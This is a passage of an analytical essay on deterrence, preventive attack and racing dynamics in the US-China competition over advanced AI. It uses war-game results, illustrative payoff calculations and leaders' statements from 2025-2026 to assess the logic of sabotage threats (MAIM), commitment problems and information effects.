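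Organisers can change the stakes of an exercise by changing its starting conditions. One version of the AI Futures exercise resembles Plan A, with an American government that is unusually worried about AI and leads an international agreement to pause. A pause in that game is weak evidence of whether a less worried government would agree to one. In another exercise, a single AI controlled nearly half of the world's computing power, and a participant thought afterwards that China could have been bolder. Players suffer no real harm when their fictional country loses, so they may take risks that a real government would refuse, or give up more easily than one would.

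RAND has built several games on the subject. In the exercises Predd and colleagues describe, participants supplied part of the payoffs themselves, and their advice depended on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders might behave as AGI arrives and spreads through their societies.

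Breakwater is the game most closely related to deterrence. RAND introduced it in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026). It is designed to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and a game this new can't support much more than that.

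Even a longer series of games cannot supply the probabilities that a deterrence calculation needs. The Republic of Agora (2024) carries an account of war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In 12 of them, the Chinese team faced defeat, and in seven of those 12 it recommended using nuclear weapons. The results then varied enormously:

| What the American team did | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
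| Withdrew | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked Chinese cities and society | 3 | Global catastrophe |
| Used nuclear weapons on Chinese military operations | 1 | Return to the position before the war |

According to the account, the probability of nuclear use cannot be inferred from these results. Even if the 12 games were a random sample of real crises, seven out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. They were not a random sample, since the same designers wrote the rules and no real leaders played. But the games show that similar crises can end in a settlement or a catastrophe, so a planner who counted on the Americans withdrawing would be taking a terrible risk.

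The same caution applies when an outcome never occurs in a series of games. Suppose sabotage failed to halt AI development in each of ten exercises. If its true chance of success were one in four, ten straight failures would still occur about 6% of the time.

Organisers could run a better experiment by playing the same game with two groups, telling one that the winner would dominate and the other that its rival would soon catch up, and comparing how often each attacked. If the true rates were 60 and 30 per cent, they would need about 42 games with each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. The total of about 84 games is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators reviewed. In an article for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson say that war games are usually run only a few times and with uncontrolled variables, even when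 their designers describe them as analytic. They also warn that games bias players towards action, which would make attacks look more likely than they are.

Simulations are better at exposing a mistaken assumption than at measuring how common it is. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An American planner who relied on American intentions to estimate how much China feared an attack would have greatly underestimated that fear.

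## When the threatening state would find an attack worth its cost

However much a rival would suffer from an attack, it can ignore the threat if it thinks the threatener would not go through with it. The threatener has its own sum to do. If it leaves the project alone, its rival may come to dominate it or may lose control of an AI that endangers everyone. If it attacks, the attack may fail, and even a success may start a war. In the simplest version, five quantities matter, all as the threatener sees them:

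- L, the expected loss if the project goes ahead undisturbed;
- a, the share of that loss that an attack would avert, between 0 and 1;
- X, the direct cost of attacking;
- w, the chance that the attack leads to a war;
- Y, the loss from that war.

An attack is worth its cost when:

**aL > X + wY**

Suppose the threatener sees a 40 per cent chance that the project will leave the threatener subordinated (valued at −250) and an 8 per cent chance of loss of control (valued at −1,250). Each adds 100 to L, so L is 200. The table shows the highest chance of war the threatener should accept if an attack costs 10 and a war would cost 1,000.

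| Expected loss from leaving the project alone | Attack averts half of it | Attack averts a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 19% |

A government that expected the war to be nuclear might value it at −10,000, and would then accept only a tenth of these risks.

The possible loss of control over AI gives even friendly states a reason to worry. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a country fully automated its AI research, its allies would have good reason for grave concern. In the example, an ally that did not fear subordination would still expect a loss of 100.

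### Promises that a stronger rival could break

War is destructive, so two governments that see one coming should prefer a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides today but one of them will have reason to break it later. A declining state may then attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival ever to attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed the idea, with an emphasis on large and rapid shifts in power.

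Suppose two countries compete for influence worth 100 a year. The declining country can insist on 60 now, but its rival will have AGI next year, and after that it will have to settle for 10. A war now would cost it 200 and keep its share at 60 for 20 years, which leaves it with 20 × 60 − 200, or 1,000. If it stays at peace, it gets only 100 + 19 × 10, or 290, even if its rival concedes all 100 this year to put off a war. Both would do better with a promise of 60 every year than with a war, but once the rival has AGI, nothing would make it concede more than 10.

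A slow decline is much less dangerous. If the declining country's share fell by 1 each year, from 60 to 41, it would collect 1,010 over the 20 years without fighting, slightly more than it could get from a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the same logic when they write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Fearon, however, doubts that AGI would shift power so far between nuclear-armed states, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state could protect its deterrent with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways of delivering a bomb. If the declining country's nuclear weapons let it keep 50 a year, a peace that began with the same concession would bring it 1,050, and it would have no reason to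 fight.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might still attack.

### What makes a preventive attack likelier

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the fullest treatment of preventive attack in the AI race. They published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, each bearing on part of the sum above.

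L depends largely on the expected shift in power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

The effectiveness of an attack, a in the formula, depends on the method and on how AI develops. A state might expect little from a cyberattack and more from missiles. If AGI requires enormous datacentres, an attacker has a few vital targets to hit, and Burdette and Demelash recommend that states disperse, harden and duplicate the datacentres.

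Cost also varies with the method, and it includes the danger of retaliation as well as the price of the operation.

The last variable is whether leaders expect conflict anyway, either as a war or as intolerable demands from a stronger rival. This expectation alone can change the decision. Suppose an attack would avert a loss of 100, but would itself cause a loss of 10 and carry a 30 per cent chance of a war that would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from attacking is 310, so a government that otherwise expected peace would not attack. A government that saw a 25 per cent chance of the same war even if it did nothing would count only the extra 5 percentage points. Its expected loss from attacking would be 60, so an attack would look worthwhile.

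Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they say leaders would have to believe four things before they "might roll the iron dice": that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that this shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that the attack would not become a general war. If each belief had an independent 50 per cent chance of taking hold, leaders would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time. The beliefs are probably not independent, since a government convinced that its survival was at stake might talk itself into the others.

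### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has it knows that the technology works, and could use it both to plan the attack and to limit the retaliation.

Suppose a state that is behind expects a loss of 200. An attack that would avert half of that loss, but cost 10 and carry a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that costs 1,000, would leave the state worse off by 10. A state with a monopoly might lose only 100 if its rival caught up. But if its attack would avert 90 per cent of that loss with a 2 per cent chance of war, and the attack and the war cost the same as before, attacking would leave it better off by 60.

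This is a problem for MAIM, which relies heavily on the state that is behind to threaten the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, then once the United States has AGI, China's threat to attack an American project is less credible than an American threat to attack a Chinese one. Restraint also becomes less attractive, because a state that holds back may be attacked by a rival that does not.

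Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AGI development into three groups. A state can protect or hide its facilities, which lowers a. It can threaten retaliation, which raises the attacker's expected cost, but this works poorly against covert attacks whose source is hard to prove. It can also offer transparency or a share of the technology, which lowers L. Protection, retaliation and sharing all weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM needs, but sharing also gives the rival less reason to race.

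Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who wrote other chapters in the collection, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure what rivals can do, so a quick and transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks the danger comes from haste, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's two explanations for war also support opposite conclusions. A quick race leaves less time for misjudgement, but it makes the shift in power more sudden, which worsens the commitment problem.

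### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

Root builds the US-China model described earlier as a series of games, adding one complication at a time. The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", sudden military breakthroughs that AGI might produce. RAND's Jim Mitre gave a Senate committee the example of an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that its first strike would prevent any cyber retaliation (Washington Times, 2025).

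The invented payoffs below show how such additions can change the game. In the middle column, a state that sabotages alone has a 10 per cent chance of getting a weapon that raises its own payoff by 20 and lowers its rival's by 20. In the last column, each state that sabotages also adds a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 4.

| Outcome for one state | Basic game | With a wonder weapon | With a wonder weapon and shared danger |
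|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It sabotages alone | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Its rival sabotages alone | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | 1 | −7 |

Whatever its rival does, a state gains 1 more from sabotage than from cooperating in the basic game, and 3 more when the weapon is possible. The shared danger makes cooperating the better choice for each state. A shared loss of 2 would have been enough to do this in the basic game, but not once the weapon was possible.

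Repeated play can help restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it adds to the instability in Root's. One possible reason is that a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough in each round becomes a 65 per cent chance over ten rounds, and a state with the weapon might no longer fear retaliation.

Fear of being struck first makes an attack more likely still. Suppose a state gets 1 if neither side strikes, loses 3 if it strikes first and loses 10 if its rival strikes first. It should strike if it thinks the chance of its rival striking is more than 36 per cent. If a powerful new weapon raises the loss from the rival's strike to 30, that threshold falls to 13 per cent.

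Root's final version adds accumulating risks, including the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the invented payoffs, a shared danger leads to cooperation because each state's conduct increases it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a second reckless country doesn't increase the danger.

A shared danger could also increase the threatener's reason to attack, because the danger raises L when only the rival is racing.

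### Whether a frightened state would strike

To support MAIM's assumption that threatened states will act, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI developers, and that military cyber units already prepare attacks on rivals' technology in much less serious disputes. They also expect governments to come to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

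Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance. If other governments agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja, an attacker would face less diplomatic backlash, but the state under attack might still retaliate.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that governments may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures in time, and that neither the United States nor China may be able to gain a decisive lead because they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. That would give a rival reason to attack only if its leaders believed it would happen before it did.

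The point about intelligence agencies is convincing for espionage and minor sabotage, but much less so for missiles. Suppose the expected loss is again 200 and a war would cost 1,000. A cyberattack that averts a tenth of the loss, costs 1 to carry out and has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war has an expected benefit of 20 and an expected cost of 6. A missile attack that averts half of the loss, costs 10 to carry out and has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war has an expected benefit of 100 and an expected cost of 210. This state would launch the cyberattack but not the missiles. Its rival can work this out and may decide to put up with the cyberattack. A state can therefore be willing to attack and still lack a credible threat strong enough to deter its rival.

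Even a willing attacker needs to know when to act. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. But the threatening state can't wait for certainty, because a rival that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to strike on a misreading.

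False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose 5 per cent of the projects they examine are dangerous, and that they flag 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of their warnings would be right. If a dangerous project meant a loss of 200, an attack that averted half of it would be worth about 32 on such a warning, and a government would hold back if attacking had a cost of 60. If the loss were 2,000, the attack would be worth about 320, and the government would have reason to attack even though the warning was probably false.

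Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks, but blame the race to superintelligence for this risk rather than MAIM. They also warn that a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

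Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to damage. The promises face the commitment problem that Fearon described, and Mazarr agrees that they would not be enough on their own. Hardened and dispersed datacentres would still offer some protection if a promise were broken. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, which would make power shift slowly and leave less reason for a preventive attack. This is probably the most important disagreement between Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM. If AI research does speed itself up sharply, power could shift quickly and Mazarr's argument would be much weaker.

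### American options if China leads

Most writers in this debate imagine China threatening an American project. In the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes also considers what the United States could do if China were about to build AGI first or had already done so. The possible responses range from diplomacy and theft to sabotage and bombing.

Stokes recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft would reduce China's advantage without destroying anything, so it might carry less risk of war. But it would be a poor way to prevent loss of control, because it could leave two countries running the same dangerous system.

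Agents could sabotage a facility from inside, or hackers could do so from outside. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct below the level of war.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as calling missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. The study's recommendations are less aggressive than the headline suggests. CNAS proposes a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. It also doubts whether AGI would bring dominance, which weakens the case for bombing.

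Dir.bg says that the study does not consider how China would probably respond to an attack on its datacentres. This omission matters because the risk of war can determine whether an attack is worthwhile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compares talk of such strikes to terrorism and stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. The editorial is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, since China has a strong incentive to make retaliation sound likely.

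Public discussion of these options may raise the risk of an attack. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the idea of bombing datacentres is taking hold in capitals around the world. If each government concludes from such talk that the other will attack anyway, both will see less reason to hold back.

### When the stakes rise for both sides

A bigger payoff from reaching advanced AI gives the rival more reason to race and the threatening state more reason to attack. Whether the two states end up at peace depends on which motive grows first.

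Suppose restraint is worth 40 to the rival, and the threatener loses whatever the rival gains by racing. An attack would destroy 80 per cent of the project's value and avert the same share of the threatener's loss. It would cost the threatener 60, including the risk of war.

| Value of an undisturbed race | Is an attack worth its cost? | Does the rival race? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No, it averts 48 | Yes, racing brings 60 | A race without an attack |
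| 150 | Yes, it averts 120 | No, racing brings 30 | Restraint |
| 400 | Yes, it averts 320 | Yes, racing brings 80 | A race and an attack |

Raising the stakes from 60 to 150 makes the threat credible and stops the race. At 400, the prize is worth pursuing even under attack. The threat stops the race at 150 only if both sides judge the payoffs correctly. A rival that mistook the threat for a bluff would race and suffer the attack.

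A greater danger of war can remove the middle case, in which the threat deters the rival. If attacking costs the threatening state 510, its threat is not credible until the prize exceeds about 640. But the rival prefers racing under attack to restraint once the prize exceeds 200, so by then it will race anyway. As the stakes rise, the outcome would then change directly from an undisturbed race to an attack.

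The outcome changes if the value of restraint is always 40 per cent of the prize. The rival will then hold back if it expects an attack, however big the prize is. Higher stakes therefore make peace more secure, because they make the threat of attack credible.

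## What leaders appear to believe about the stakes

All the payoffs described so far come from analysts, but deterrence depends on what a few people in Washington and Beijing believe the payoffs are. Leaders' speeches are weak evidence of what they believe, because they are speaking to voters, investors and foreign rivals at once. A government's actions are stronger evidence when it spends money, hurts its own companies or gives something up in a negotiation, because it has less reason to accept such losses for show.

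### Washington

In *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Those benefits are large, but the runner-up could still gain something. President Trump sounded more absolute in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. He responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

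Read literally, the slogan describes a winner-takes-all race. In other posts that week, Trump valued AI for a more ordinary reason, economic growth, which two countries can both have. He called AI and datacentres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

The administration's actions do not show which he believes. RedState reports that in June 2026 the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds. Officials probably thought the models were strategically important, since the block hurt an American company. But the Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from government use, which would be an odd way to treat a leading developer if a lead of a few months could decide everything. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military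 SI* notes that the government also allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Officials may hope to keep China dependent on American technology, but the sales would be hard to justify if coming second meant subjugation.

Spending on AI can be compared with spending on the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put the project's cost at 0.4 per cent of US GDP by 1944, which would be about $120 billion today. Stargate, the datacentre venture that Trump announced in January 2025, was to spend $500 billion over four years, a similar rate at $125 billion a year. Private investors are supplying most of that money, though, so it is better evidence of what companies hope to earn than of what the government would pay to win.

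After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Whether he believes in that lead affects what his refusal to slow down implies about his fear of disaster. In the winner-takes-all model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader would pause to avoid a much smaller disaster than one of two equals would. If Trump privately thinks the race is close, he could fear a disaster a great deal and still refuse to slow down. If he believes his own claim, he must either fear the disaster much less or put its probability well below the model's 15 per cent.

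Trump's remarks about the danger of AI changed over the autumn. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If he meant it, his calculation included the prize but no shared loss. He was also defending an industry he had championed, though, weeks before the midterm elections. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed watching, according to VOA. He seems to give the danger some weight, but not enough to sacrifice the US lead.

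### Beijing

Xi has warned about AI's dangers for longer. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity, according to CSET's translation. The newsletter ChinaTalk judged his language on safety more forward-leaning than in 2018. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he referred to "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication.

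The phrase may mean less than it seems to. DigiChina finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. In the same speech, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*, but a government worried mainly about hackers or political unrest would want the same measures. Xi was also presenting China as a leader in global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he criticised countries that overstretch the idea of national security, a likely reference to American chip controls.

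Technical documents, which have less of a foreign audience, show varying levels of concern about loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in a safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body. But the newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Since that ranking was based on probability, the think tank could still consider the disaster enormous, and its ranking could change quickly if AI progressed faster than it expected.

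Chinese officials appear to take the danger of AI seriously, even though their reaction to Amodei's appeal could suggest otherwise. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Chinese authorities released a new version of the safety framework the same day. The next day, Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

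These positions are compatible, because Amodei had asked for more than a slowdown. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A Chinese government that greatly feared loss of control could still reject a package that kept China in second place. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports that Trump said China would "not stand in the way" of AI. Each government could treat the other's refusal as a reason for its own, which is how two players in a stag hunt end up racing.

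Beijing's plans put most emphasis on using AI. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives top priority to AI Plus, which aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that state funding favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research. Gruzer (2026), in *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, describes a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (nearly $150 billion) that covers robotics and other new technologies as well as AI. A country can gain from automated factories without being the first to invent AGI. If these plans reflect what Chinese leaders want, those leaders see a fairly small difference in payoff between reaching AGI first and reaching it second.

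Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation that follows China closely, disagrees. It thinks Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as inseparable and has written AGI into its plans for national modernisation. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the plan's reference to AGI notable but "careful and brief". The evidence suggests that Beijing is putting adoption first for now. However, a published plan would not reveal a secret project, and a government could focus on adoption because it expected to copy the leader quickly.

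### What the autumn diplomacy produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

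Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes these remarks, but VOA notes that no written statement included the agreement. In 2024 the White House had announced a narrower understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

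These steps show little about how either government values the stakes, because they required so little sacrifice. Even a government that thought AI could never escape control would want to know whether an attack on its power grid came from its rival or from a malfunctioning program. Neither government announced a limit on training or an inspection scheme, which would have meant giving up some of the gains from advanced AI. They also did not announce a red line of the kind that MAIM requires.

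Both governments were willing to talk about a shared danger, but they were prepared to make greater sacrifices for a better position in the AI race. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

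### Whether public alarm moves governments

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. In their model, this fear would make a pause more likely. The table lists most of their evidence alongside what happened later.

| Their indicator | What it showed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people backed a six-month pause | Developers kept training larger models |
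| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers had to share safety test results with the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks | The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institutes, from November 2023 | Britain and the United States created official bodies to study AI risks | In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names |

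They also cite American polls. In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and in another poll 61 per cent thought it posed risks to humanity. By 2025, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. The questions differ too much for the polls to show a trend. The polls also do not measure C, how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning, because a voter may fear extinction and still think losing to China would be worse.

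The American reversals came after a change of president, with no sign that the public had become less worried. Government policy therefore seems to depend more on who is in office than on the general level of concern. The warnings of September 2026 were a stronger test because they came from the heads of three leading AI companies. The presidents agreed on the incident channel within two weeks, and Trump later softened his language. But officials had planned the summit before the warnings, and neither country announced a slowdown. Alarm may have helped put AI on the agenda without changing the pace of development.

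Opposition to AI can also affect a race without changing anyone's view of C. The New Republic cites an August 2026 survey in which 75 per cent of Americans opposed datacentre development in their communities. If local resistance delayed construction, it would slow the United States regardless of what the president thought about the risk of extinction.

### When leaders think they are losing

A gain of 50 and an avoided loss of 50 add the same amount to an expected value, but people often weigh them differently, according to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they already have or feel entitled to. They tend to be cautious when choosing between likely gains and to gamble when choosing between likely losses.

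In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told participants about a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described a programme as saving 200 of them for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one in three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

Suppose restraint guarantees a state a payoff of 50, while racing brings 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. By expected value, the state should race if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a leader who judges gains and losses against the state's present position would race only if the chance were at least 71 per cent. A leader who regards the 100 as already theirs sees restraint as a loss of 50, and would race if the chance were at least 36 per cent. The estimates come from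 25 students considering hypothetical sums of money, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to how national leaders behave.

Some evidence suggests that politicians behave in the same general way. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that describing a choice as a gain or a loss strongly affected the risks they would take. In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), the political scientist Rose McDermott applies the theory to President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. Carter faced mounting losses at home and abroad, and chose a dangerous mission that his secretary of state opposed. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 also fits the theory.

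Historical cases are much weaker evidence than experiments. Jack Levy, another political scientist, warned in 1997 that researchers find it hard to identify a leader's reference point independently of the choice they want to explain. Carter may also have simply thought the rescue had a good chance of succeeding.

Trump speaks of the American lead as something the country already owns and intends to keep. If he came to believe that China had caught up, he might therefore see parity as a loss and take more risk to reverse it. Chinese leaders might see themselves as catching up, which would make progress a gain, or as victims of an American attempt to hold them down. New chip restrictions encourage the second view. A threat may make a rival more willing to gamble if it leaves the rival feeling it has already lost. A concession that lets the rival see restraint as a gain could work better than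 its material value suggests.

### What companies and politicians stand to gain

Companies build the AI, and their payoffs differ from their country's. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of earning its company 100 and benefiting the country by 300, and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the country 5,000. In a disaster, the company can lose only what it owns, say 100. The project's expected value is then 80 for the company and −230 for the country.

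Competition at home widens the gap between a company's stakes and its country's. If one American company beats another to AGI, the loser's investors may lose nearly everything, but the United States still has AGI. A company therefore has a reason to race even when no foreign rival is close. Similarly, the ambitions of Chinese companies are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues mention that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American pause would benefit China, citing a superintelligence roadmap from the head of Alibaba with more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap shows what one company hopes to build, while the government's own plans stress adoption.

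University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) points out that when a laboratory reports a failure, everyone becomes safer, but any resulting harm falls on the laboratory, which may also expose weaknesses to attackers. If laboratories keep quiet for this reason, leaders will hear of too few failures and underestimate the danger.

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he took the unusual request as a sign of a hoax. People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. But a slowdown that bound every company might do little harm to the leading ones, and Amodei's version would also have held back Chinese competitors, so the appeal is consistent with both sincere fear and the pursuit of commercial advantage.

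Politicians have private payoffs as well. The New Republic reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies pursuing AI. Those purchases are small compared with his fortune, which the magazine puts at $6.5 billion, so elections and the stock market probably matter more to him. A slowdown in AI could quickly hurt him on both, while a disaster it prevented might have come after he left office. Xi faces no such elections, but the Party fears unrest. Caixin Global attributes some of Beijing's caution about AI to concern about disruption of the labour market. That concern would give Chinese leaders a reason to slow down even if they thought loss of control was impossible.

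### What each side knows about the other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually made a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how far luck can upset the result. Their two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. If a state's performance is ahead by k, its chance of winning is:

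**1/(1 + e^(−mk))**

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When k is 0.1, the leader has a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. Luck matters less when m is higher, which usually makes the race more dangerous, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

Their main result compares races by what each state knows about capabilities. A race in which neither state knows any capability, even its own, is never riskier than one in which each knows only its own. Compared with the second case, making both capabilities public adds to the danger only if the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, the change occurs when decisiveness (m) is about 6.

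Public information has two opposite effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, since the laggard has little hope and the leader little to fear, but they cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. When m is high, the second effect is stronger because a tiny advantage settles a close race. When m is lower, cutting corners gains little even against an equal, so openness makes the race safer overall.

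Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about production. The United States rushed to build missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, the first satellite, is an example of the opposite effect. Its launch in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme he had neglected.

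The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as it could if both states tested dangerous systems. For bitter enemies who do not know their own capabilities, safety effort can fall by half when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each state has less reason to be cautious because part of the benefit of its caution depends on what its rival does.

The effect of revealing that an AI race is close depends largely on m, the degree to which a small lead decides the race. If automated research makes leads compound, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, m is high. Convincing Trump that the American lead is two or three months rather than a year or more could then make the United States more reckless. If chance discoveries often let the laggard overtake, the same disclosure would be less dangerous, and regular openness might help. Nobody has measured m for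 AI, and a state may lie about its progress, as Khrushchev did.

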